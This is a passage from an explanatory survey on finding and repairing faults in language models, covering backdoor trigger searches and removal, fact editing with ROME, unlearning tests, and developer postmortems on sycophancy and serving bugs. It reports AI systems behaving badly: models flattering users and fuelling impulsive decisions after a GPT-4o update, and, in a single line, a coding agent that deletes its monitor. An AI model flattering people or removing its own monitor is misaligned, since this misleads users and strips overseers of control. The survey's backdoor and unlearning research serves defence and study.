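A search for the trigger ranked words by how strongly the fine-tuned weights responded to them. For some backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second. But it ranked just as high in control models that had seen the same prompts in training and learned to answer them normally. The ranking showed which words the model had learned to detect during fine-tuning, but not whether those words caused harmful behaviour. To find that out, an auditor has to add each candidate to a prompt and see whether the behaviour changes.

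Even a string that passes this test may not be the planted trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) created about 800 backdoored models and assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. They mixed the planted trigger into a list of about 24,000 random tokens and tried every entry. The trigger was the most effective entry in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and among the top three in 17. In one model where it came first, 97% of the random tokens also produced the unwanted answer, so its rank there meant little. A real defender couldn't be sure that the trigger was on the list. When the researchers searched for it with gradients instead, they never found it, but they did find jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

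Reese and colleagues report a similar problem with "natural Trojans". A model can learn a shortcut by accident, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit it much as they would a planted trigger. Whether a trigger was planted matters to someone investigating sabotage, but it matters less for repair, since a string that reliably makes a model misbehave needs fixing either way.

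The methods covered so far compare as follows.

| Method | Verdict | Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Cleaned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse*, for image classifiers | Yes | Yes, or a working substitute | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's probe | Only once a triggered prompt arrives | No | No | No |
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | Often, at least in part | Yes, by running the trigger | No |
| Comparison of weights by Petrowitsch and colleagues | No | Candidates only | Often, as a word in a list | No |
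| List of tokens tried by Hughes and colleagues | Sometimes | If it is on the list | The defender must already know it | No |

### Removing a backdoor from a language model

The TrojAI report describes the complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem. The program's teams could weaken a backdoor, but they couldn't be certain that nothing remained, and they had to avoid damaging the model's normal performance.

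Hughes and colleagues ran into both difficulties when they tried to remove backdoors by cutting out parts of the models, without using the trigger. One backdoor stopped models from refusing harmful requests. Its success rate fell from about 21% to 10% when half of the attention heads were removed, and to about 7% when half of the MLP layers were removed. Another backdoor made answers strongly negative in tone, and similar cuts lowered its success rate from 46% to about 26%. In both cases, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by about a quarter. When the researchers removed 90%, the models did no better than guessing on MMLU, yet the second backdoor worked in 61% to 81% of cases, more often than before any cuts. None of these cuts counts as a repair, because all of them did serious damage and left some of the backdoor in place.

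Removing a backdoor more precisely requires knowing which parts of the model carry it. As with deception probes, the parts that best detect the trigger aren't always the best place to intervene. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that make a model continue English text in French or German. Some latents in the attention and MLP parts detected the trigger almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the change of language. Removing latents from the running total that passes between layers could stop it.

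Several recent methods try to remove backdoors without searching for their triggers. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) aims to remove unknown backdoors through internal mechanisms that different backdoors share, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also targets unknown triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* provides some evidence for shared mechanisms. It reports that triggers make a model's internal representation of a harmful request resemble that of a harmless one. If most backdoors work this way, a defender could target that change without knowing the trigger. A backdoor that inserts flaws into ordinary code might not work this way, since the request is already harmless.

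### Undetectable backdoors and removal without detection

Sometimes a defender can't reliably tell whether a model has a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can give any classifier a backdoor that nobody can detect by trying inputs in a feasible amount of time. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can forge a digital signature in a reasonable time. For certain learning algorithms, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. This stronger result doesn't cover the way developers normally train language models.

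Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that ordinary data poisoning can't hide a trigger this well. If the attacker influences training only through the labels on poisoned examples, the model has to learn from those examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. But access to the model's weights doesn't give the defender those examples, and Kaneko notes that reconstructing the rule is a separate task from detecting or removing the backdoor.

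For some problems, a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. Their proof uses a known property of the correct answers and holds whatever the model is like inside. The defender only needs to ask the model questions, and works out the answer to one question from the model's answers to other, random questions.

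Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is the last two digits of 7 times the input. The defender knows that the answer comes from a fixed multiple of the input, but not which multiple. A backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer for the input 5. The defender picks a random number, say 40, and asks about 45 and 40 instead of 5. The model correctly answers 15 (from 315) and 80 (from 280). Subtracting gives −65, and adding 100 to return to the range 0 to 99 gives 35, the correct answer for 5.

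Each question sent to the model is random when taken alone, so the attacker's chosen input almost never reaches it. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the defender can lower that rate by repeating the process and taking the most common answer. The backdoor is still in the weights, but it no longer controls the answers that users receive. The defender hasn't found the trigger or even established that there is one.

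Defenders can therefore sometimes repair a model without first detecting or diagnosing a backdoor. But the method works only if the defender knows a rule that connects the correct answers to different questions, and nobody has such a rule for requests to write code or give advice.

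## Does knowing where a model stores something help to change it?

A defender who can't work around a model's fault from outside, and doesn't want to discard the model, has to change its weights. Model editing means changing a small part of the weights to alter a particular fact or behaviour. Finding where the model stores that fact or behaviour might show which weights to change. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on facts, which are easier to score than deception or sabotage. For example, they can check whether a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle".

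### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with a method called causal tracing. It restores internal states one at a time in a corrupted run to see which ones bring back the original answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the Space Needle. The method needs three kinds of run:

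1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the model's representation of the words "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back the saved activations at one token and one layer. The later layers then continue from there as usual.

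The result for that token and layer is

tracing effect = *p*(Seattle | noised subject, restored activations) − *p*(Seattle | noised subject)

If the restored activations brought the probability back to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the 0.922 that the noise removed. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the model carries the information. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together. Averaged over many facts, the map highlights MLP blocks in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject (here, the end of "Needle").

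### Rewriting the fact

This map motivated an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing). It changes a single matrix, *W*, which produces the output of one MLP block. ROME treats *W* as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the input to *W* when the model reads the subject, and the value is what the block then adds to the running total.

Suppose an engineer wants the model to put the Space Needle in Portland. As *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the procedure, ROME records the key *k* at the last token of "Space Needle". It then searches for a value *v* that would make the model answer "Portland" if it replaced the matrix's output. Finally, it adds a matrix *Δ* chosen so that

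(*W* + *Δ*)*k* ≈ *v*

The smallest change that achieves this exactly is

*Δ* = (*v* − *Wk*)*k*ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*k*)

For example, suppose *k* is (1, 2), the matrix currently turns it into (5, 0), and the desired value is (0, 5). The difference is (−5, 5) and *k*ᵀ*k* is 5, so the rows of *Δ* are (−1, −2) and (1, 2). Both rows are multiples of *k*, which is why the change has rank one. Multiplying *Δ* by *k* gives the required difference, (−5, 5). Multiplying it by a key at right angles to *k*, such as (2, −1), gives (0, 0), so the edit does not change that key's value. But the key (1, 0) partly overlaps with *k*, so its value shifts by (−1, 1). ROME uses statistics about the keys of other subjects to limit such side effects.

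An edit should change the answer to the original prompt and to paraphrases of it, while leaving similar subjects as they were. For example, an edit that places Paris in another country shouldn't also move Marseille. On GPT-J, ordinary fine-tuning installed the new fact every time, but the model then got nearly 90% of the prompts about similar subjects wrong. Meng and colleagues reported that ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases and left similar subjects unchanged. When they tried ROME at different layers, it worked best near those that tracing had highlighted, which they took as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

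### Does tracing pick the right layer?

That agreement held for averages over many facts, and Hase and colleagues checked whether it also held for individual facts. If an edit works best where the model stores the fact, editing layer 6 should work better for facts that tracing locates at layer 6 than for facts it locates elsewhere. They took 652 facts that GPT-J already knew and edited each one at nine of the model's 28 layers. Their main measure of success was the increase in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase.

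At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits there worked very slightly worse on the facts that tracing had placed there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The researchers then measured how well each piece of information predicted success across all nine layers.

| Information used | Variance in edit success explained |
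|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing where tracing had found a particular fact added only 0.1 percentage points. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing other layers still changed those facts.

ROME's edits succeeded so consistently that there was little variation to predict. Average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues found much the same result with other editing methods, another model, another dataset, a different way of locating facts, and scores based on paraphrases and similar subjects.

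They also tested whether tracing would be more useful for edits with other goals. Besides replacing a fact, they tried erasing it, strengthening it, and making the model give the answer it had given in the corrupted run. Tracing still explained very little of how well the edits worked. It helped somewhat with a variant called Fact Forcing, which trains the model to give the correct answer even when noise hides the subject. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the model has to answer "Spain" while noise obscures the university's name. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing then explained about 3 percentage points of additional variance, a small but statistically significant amount. Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it closely resembles causal tracing, since both involve recovering the right answer from a noised subject.

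Tracing did help to identify the subject's last token as a generally good place to edit. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing that token's importance, and ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. But engineers couldn't use tracing to choose which layer to edit for a particular fact.

### Why can an edit work in the wrong place?

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so. This is plausible because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. If layers 5 and 17 each add 3 units of support for "Seattle" over "Portland", an edit that makes layer 10 add 7 units for "Portland" will change the answer, even though layer 10 played no part in recalling the original fact. The researchers find this explanation incomplete, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier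 ones, and reordering layers badly damages a model.

Many studies still check a proposed location by editing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested how much evidence this check provides. They started with an existing technique for making a model more truthful. It trains a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, picks the 16 heads whose probes best separate true answers from false ones, and adds a fixed vector to the output of each. They rated the model by multiplying its truthfulness score by its informativeness score, so that it couldn't do well with empty answers.

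At first the 16 heads looked special, because the technique worked much better on them than on 16 randomly chosen heads. Applying it to random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. The difference was far too large to be chance (*p* = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸).

But the technique calculates its vectors from the same activations that it uses to choose the heads. Where a probe does badly, the vector may be mostly noise, so the edit can fail even if the head could control truthfulness. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads by training the model to prefer true answers to false ones, while allowing it to change only what those heads contribute. At the 16 heads picked by the probes, this worked about as well as training with no restriction on which heads could change, but it often worked just as well at random sets of 16 heads.

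Sixteen heads might give training enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour. The researchers then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and found five that were each enough to match unrestricted training. None of the five had high probe accuracy. The heads picked by the probes kept a slight advantage only when the model rated answers that someone else had written.

An engineer who had tested only one of those five heads could easily have concluded that it was the model's "truthfulness head". As with steering, a successful edit shows that changing one place is enough to change the behaviour, but not that the behaviour normally arises there or that the change has to be made there. To support a claim about location, researchers need at least to compare the edit with equally well-optimised edits elsewhere. They need still stronger evidence if they plan to monitor the model's honesty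 by watching a few heads, because a change elsewhere could make the model lie without any visible change in those heads.

### Is the old answer gone or only hidden?

In the running-total example, the edit at layer 10 leaves the old fact intact. Layers 5 and 17 still add 6 units for "Seattle", and layer 10 merely outweighs them. If later training weakened layer 10's contribution from 7 units to 5, the old answer would come back. It might also come back if a question used a format that layer 10 responded to less strongly.

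This matters most for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, particular knowledge, such as private addresses or dangerous biology. Researchers can check whether the knowledge is gone with a relearning test. They split the forgotten facts into two halves, retrain the model on one half, and ask about the other. The retraining data doesn't contain the answers to the second half, so if the model can now give them, they were probably still in its weights. This only works if the facts are independent. If a developer makes a model forget that a group of athletes all play basketball, retraining on half of them lets it guess the rest.

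In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used this test to compare ways of locating a fact. They argue that a model recalls a fact in two stages. When it reads an athlete's name, certain MLP blocks look up the sport and add it to the model's representation of the athlete. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing measures effects on the final answer, so Guo and colleagues suspected that it would mostly pick out the extraction components, and that edits based on it would leave the lookup intact.

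The researchers trained probes to predict an athlete's sport and identified the lookup layers as those where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion weights to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In each run, they trained only the components that one method had located, and they kept the number of trainable weights the same across the main methods.

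After relearning, the models edited at locations found by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten answers, compared with about 20% for those edited at the lookup layers. The lookup edits also carried over much better to multiple-choice questions. Probes could still detect the original sport for nearly every athlete in the early layers of the models edited through causal tracing, which is further evidence that those edits had only hidden the facts.

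Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, since edits based on it often did no better than updating the whole model. But they dispute the broader conclusion that knowing the location doesn't help. Their evidence on relearning comes from only one of their tasks, because the forgotten answers in the others were either too easy to relearn or too hard to recover after any edit. When the task was to change the sport of every athlete in one sport, most locations worked about equally well.

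Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, reached a similar conclusion by inspecting the weights. They located sets of weights that encode particular concepts and checked what unlearning did to them. Existing methods mostly stopped the model from using these weights and barely changed the weights themselves. Directly removing the weights eliminated the knowledge and made the model harder to attack.

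### Experiments with a known storage location

When an edit at a supposed location fails, the location may be wrong. To rule this out, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, chose the location themselves. They first trained two models on 90% of a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors, which the models were supposed to keep. They then randomly selected a tenth of the value vectors, the rows of weights from which MLP blocks build their output, and taught the models the remaining questions while allowing only those vectors to change. The knowledge to be forgotten therefore had to come from changes to those vectors.

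Finally, they tried to remove the learned answers in two ways. One changed only the vectors that stored the answers, and the other changed only the same number of randomly chosen vectors elsewhere. If location mattered, the first should have offered a better trade-off between forgetting those answers and keeping the rest. They compared the two across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures of the trade-off, and none of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference (every *p*-value was above 0.3). With one method on Llama 3.1 8B, changing the random vectors scored 0.625 and changing the correct ones scored 0.619, where higher is better.

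Most unlearning methods target only the model's final output, and many different changes to the weights can produce the same output. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried training each MLP block to reproduce the output it had given before the model learned the answers. Changing the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as changing the right ones. Other parts of the model could evidently compensate for the added knowledge.

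Existing methods for choosing where to unlearn did even worse. Lee and colleagues tested three of them on ordinary models, and all three gave a worse trade-off than random vectors.

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, used a similar idea but reached the opposite conclusion. They taught language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights the personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. They let each group's details change only its own randomly scattered 5% of the eligible weights. They then tried to make the models forget people from three of the groups.

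They measured precision by how well signs of the unlearning distinguished the storing weights from the rest, scored as an AUROC (0.5 is chance). They compared three existing methods with OracleGrad, which was given the storing weights and could change only those. OracleGrad was therefore expected to have high precision, so its other results are more informative. The table shows the results for email addresses in the smaller model. The middle columns give the share of tokens that the model still reproduced correctly.

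| Method | Precision | Forgotten addresses | Details to be kept | Change on MMLU, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | 58.8% | +0.1 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | 98.0% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | 100.0% | −1.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | 100.0% | −1.2 |

SimNPO suppressed most of the addresses, though its changes were barely concentrated in the weights that stored them. It also damaged the larger model, lowering its MMLU scores by 25 to 31 points depending on the type of detail. OracleGrad never lowered MMLU scores by more than 1.5 points.

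Boglioni and colleagues then retrained the models on other people's details and asked about the forgotten people again. Unlike in Guo and colleagues' relearning test, the retraining included none of the forgotten facts. OracleGrad leaked the fewest people's email addresses, SimNPO leaked more, and the other two methods leaked many. But for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO resisted relearning as well as OracleGrad did. Targeting the weights that stored the information was therefore not always necessary even for lasting removal, at least against this fairly simple attack.

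### Why do the two experiments disagree?

Lee and colleagues' main comparison measured what the models could still produce immediately after unlearning, whereas the clearest advantage for email addresses in *LACUNA* appeared after retraining. Models that answer equally well immediately after unlearning can still differ in how easily retraining brings back the old answers.

Lee and colleagues applied the same unlearning method to the right and wrong places, so only the location varied. But OracleGrad used a different unlearning method from its three competitors, and its advantage could come partly from that difference. A stronger test would apply one method to the storing weights and to random ones, and retrain both models.

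Neither experiment shows how models normally store what they learn, because in both the researchers dictated where the information was stored. Ordinary training can change every weight, and it may spread a fact so widely that no small set of weights holds it. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. If it is common, an oracle for an ordinary model might have no precise location to identify.

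A method can correctly identify where a model stores a fact without identifying the best place to change it. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts by training either its original weights or a small add-on module. Their locating method distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.981. But changing the add-on module removed the fact more effectively in 35 of 36 cases, so the storage location was the better place to intervene in only 17.

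Qian and colleagues therefore choose weights by predicting what an unlearning step would do to each group of them. A group scores higher for expected forgetting and lower for expected damage to other knowledge. The best choice depended on the unlearning method, and the selections for two closely related methods overlapped little. On questions about fictitious authors, their approach beat most existing ways of selecting weights, but its lead over random selection was tiny. On the *LACUNA* models, the ranking of methods changed with the type of personal detail and, in one comparison, with the random seed.

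### Locations that move during training

Repairing a model can make an earlier map of it out of date. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the circuits for several tasks while fine-tuning two models with 7 and 8 billion weights. At each stage, they measured how much every connection between components affected the answer, and added up the changes since the start. The circuits shifted substantially, even for tasks that the model already did well.

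Attention components shifted more than MLP components. Earlier research links attention mainly to skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern, and MLP components mainly to facts. Chen and colleagues conclude that a map of where a model stores a skill goes out of date faster than a map of where it stores a fact.

They then fine-tuned a model on arithmetic while allowing only 800 components to change. Choosing the 800 from the arithmetic circuit gave better results than fine-tuning everything, but choosing 800 at random worked about as well. The improvement seems to have come from limiting how many components could change, rather than from locating the arithmetic circuit.

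They found a slightly different result when they compared unlearning a skill (continuing repeated patterns) with unlearning facts (hazardous biology). In the table, "forgotten" is the share of target-task questions the model got wrong, and "kept" is its accuracy on a separate set of general questions.

| Components changed | Biology: forgotten | Biology: kept | Patterns: forgotten | Patterns: kept |
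|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.5% | 46.7% | 87.3% | 32.4% |
| Random | 71.6% | 44.1% | 95.2% | 35.9% |
| Located | 73.6% | 45.7% | 95.5% | 36.7% |

For biology, the located components beat the random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 points on retention. For patterns, the gains were only 0.3 and 0.8 points. This fits the idea that maps of facts stay accurate for longer, but the advantage is small in both cases.

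If outdated maps are the problem, a map of the fine-tuned model should work better. Chen and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the model once without restrictions, locating the arithmetic circuit, and then starting again with only those components free to change. This gave substantially better results on arithmetic and general questions. The method isn't practical yet, because it takes a complete round of training to find out which components to train. Chen and colleagues suggest that the gradients available at the start might help predict where the circuit will end up.

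### What must the repair achieve?

An engineer who only wants to change what a model says can usually do so without knowing where the original behaviour is. ROME changed facts at layers where tracing hadn't found them, and changing a single random head could be enough to make a model more truthful. A good general rule about which kinds of layer to edit, followed by a test of the result, may be more useful than tracing the particular fact.

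A repair also has to avoid damaging other behaviour, and the evidence that knowing the location helps with this is mixed. OracleGrad did little damage, but Lee and colleagues found no benefit from using the right vectors with the same unlearning method. The damage may depend more on how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with everything else in the model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia. For a share of the training that varied between models, they confined what the models learned from biology articles to a small set of weights, which made the models represent biology more separately from other subjects. They then applied the same unlearning methods to all six.

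When the models forgot the same amount of biology, those that stored it most separately lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled model under two of the three unlearning methods. The difference was much smaller under the third. The unusual training may also have changed the models in other ways, but the data and unlearning methods were the same for all of them. Even an engineer who knows exactly which weights hold some biology could be unable to change them safely if chemistry depends on the same weights.

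The evidence that location helps is strongest where the old behaviour must not come back. Guo and colleagues and Boglioni and colleagues found cases where edits aimed at the source of the knowledge resisted relearning better than other edits. Those cases cover one set of sports facts and one type of personal detail, so they don't establish a general rule. They show that an edited model can pass tests of its answers while the original knowledge remains easy to recover, which means the edit only patched the symptom.

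How much this matters depends on who can retrain the model. If a developer releases the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, which may soon expose the hidden knowledge. A company that keeps its weights private faces less risk from outsiders, but it could accidentally undo its own repair the next time it fine-tunes the model. It should repeat its tests after every round of training and include questions in formats that the repair didn't use.

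Developers can also prepare for a repair before they know they will need one. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training, so that its location is known from the start. However, their models failed to learn the personal details reliably when each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights. The method also works only for material that a developer can label in advance, which excludes unforeseen behaviour such as a coding agent's habit of deleting its monitor.

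## How have developers traced misbehaviour in released models to its origin?

Nobody planted the faults in released models, so developers have no known cause to check their explanations against. They have to work back from complaints, but they can use records that outsiders rarely see, such as reward scores, training data, server logs and earlier versions of the model. Some have published what they found, including explanations they later had to revise.

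### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, users of OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.1 complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked them to include it in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in harmless metaphors, and the increases didn't seem especially alarming.

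Mentions of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time staff looked at which users' responses contained them. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. On those figures, the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT.

The Nerdy system prompt was an obvious possible cause, since it told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. OpenAI also suspected that training was amplifying the habit, because mentions of goblins had become more common from one release to the next. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality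 tended to give higher scores to outputs containing either word.

A third of the goblin mentions still came from responses without the Nerdy prompt, although training had applied this reward only with it. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training. Both rose by nearly the same proportion, which suggested that the habit was spreading to responses without the prompt. Fine-tuning may have spread it further, because developers often fine-tune models on answers that earlier models wrote, and GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The data also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

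OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned the creatures less. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to the model's prompt in Codex.

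The evidence is stronger for some parts of this account than for others.

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Most goblins came from Nerdy responses | A count of words in ChatGPT's traffic | Shown |
| The Nerdy reward favoured creature words | Scores for paired outputs | Shown |
| The reward made the habit grow | The reward's preference, and the rise during training | Inferred |
| The habit spread to other responses | The parallel rise without the prompt | Inferred |
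| Reused answers spread it further | Creature words in the fine-tuning data | Inferred |

OpenAI doesn't report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, which would test the inferred claims. Some other reward that favoured goblins under every prompt could also produce a parallel rise, although the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out in the audit.

Outside researchers have tested whether this kind of spread is plausible. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models to say "goblin" under one system prompt, then tested them under others. The habit spread widely when they taught it under "You are a helpful assistant", but mostly didn't spread when they taught it under some other prompts. They repeated this with 15 prompts and three other behaviours. The more a prompt shifted a model's activations away from their default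 state before training, the less the behaviour spread afterwards, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models.

What a model learned under a particular prompt also spread more widely if the model had already learned something without a system prompt, even a different behaviour. OpenAI's explanation is believable because a commercial model goes through many rounds of training. But Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit through examples instead of rewards, and their results don't show how far a habit would spread from the Nerdy prompt in a much larger model.

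### A flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had dealt with a more serious case a year earlier. On Thursday 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, which reached every user by the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

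OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said that the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but together they "may have played a part in tipping the scales".

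The change OpenAI describes in most detail is a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer to hear that they are right, so this reward can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that a model's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

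Restoring the old version was a fairly good counterfactual test of the update as a whole, but it reversed every change at once, so it couldn't show which ones mattered. To separate the effects of three changes, a developer would have to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination. OpenAI normally tests small adjustments to training one at a time before combining them, which can miss a fault that appears only when two are combined. Its account describes no experiment that separates the changes, so the thumbs-up reward remains a likely contributor, but the size of its effect is unknown.

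Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically complain about sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. The broader evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave those results more weight than the testers' unease and later called this the wrong decision.

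### Three bugs that looked like one

Sometimes the fault is in the software that runs the model rather than in the model itself. In early August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says that these reports were at first hard to distinguish from the usual complaints, and that the company began investigating only in late August. The company eventually found three bugs.

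| Bug | Started | Effect | Fix began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers, mainly from Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Some servers had the wrong settings | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| New code for choosing tokens triggered a compiler bug | 25–26 August | The most likely token sometimes dropped out | 4 September |

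The bugs overlapped in time but affected different models and platforms, so users' reports contradicted one another. The first bug initially sent only 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sharply increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the routine change.

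A broad evaluation can easily miss a fault like this. Suppose Claude normally answers 90% of test questions correctly, but only 80% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 89.92%. By the formula used earlier for comparing two rates, an evaluator would need about 2.2 million questions before the change and as many after it to notice the drop reliably. With 16% of requests misrouted, the evaluator would need about 5,900 before and after. But an engineer who already suspected the servers could compare correct and incorrect routing with about 200 questions for each.

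Anthropic gives further reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so its test scores barely changed. To reproduce a bug, engineers often needed conversations that users hadn't reported, but privacy rules limited their access to them.

Anthropic's public explanation changed during the investigation. On 9 September, its status page notice *Model output quality* (2025) listed two bugs as resolved and said the company was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of models affected by the second bug. Its full account, published later, traced corrupted output in Opus 4.1 to the wrongly configured servers.

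The compiler bug had a longer history, beginning in December 2024, when Anthropic found that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely token even with settings that should have guaranteed its selection. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to calculations that mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, so the most likely token could differ between steps. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed.

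That exposed another bug, which the workaround had been hiding for months. The engineers had correctly diagnosed one fault, but this second one caused the same symptom. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for some batch sizes it returned completely wrong results. The bug was hard to reproduce because it could come and go depending on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method.

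Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it also affected Sonnet 4. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

Much the same thing happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three product changes:

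- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the agent faster.
- On 26 March, it introduced a feature that should have cleared old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of answers.

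The combined effect again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic's own evaluations didn't reproduce it at first. Two unrelated experiments masked the clearing bug, which staff took more than a week to find and confirm. Engineers also removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each, using a wider set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the length limit, and Anthropic removed that instruction. Removing lines in this way is a true counterfactual test, and it was easy to run because changing a prompt requires no retraining.

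An outsider, Stella Laurenzo, also measured the decline. Her audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, described by InfoQ (2026), found less reasoning and a shift from studying code first to editing it straight away. Her records could show how the agent's behaviour had changed, but finding the cause required Anthropic's list of its own software changes.

### A Mandarin writing habit

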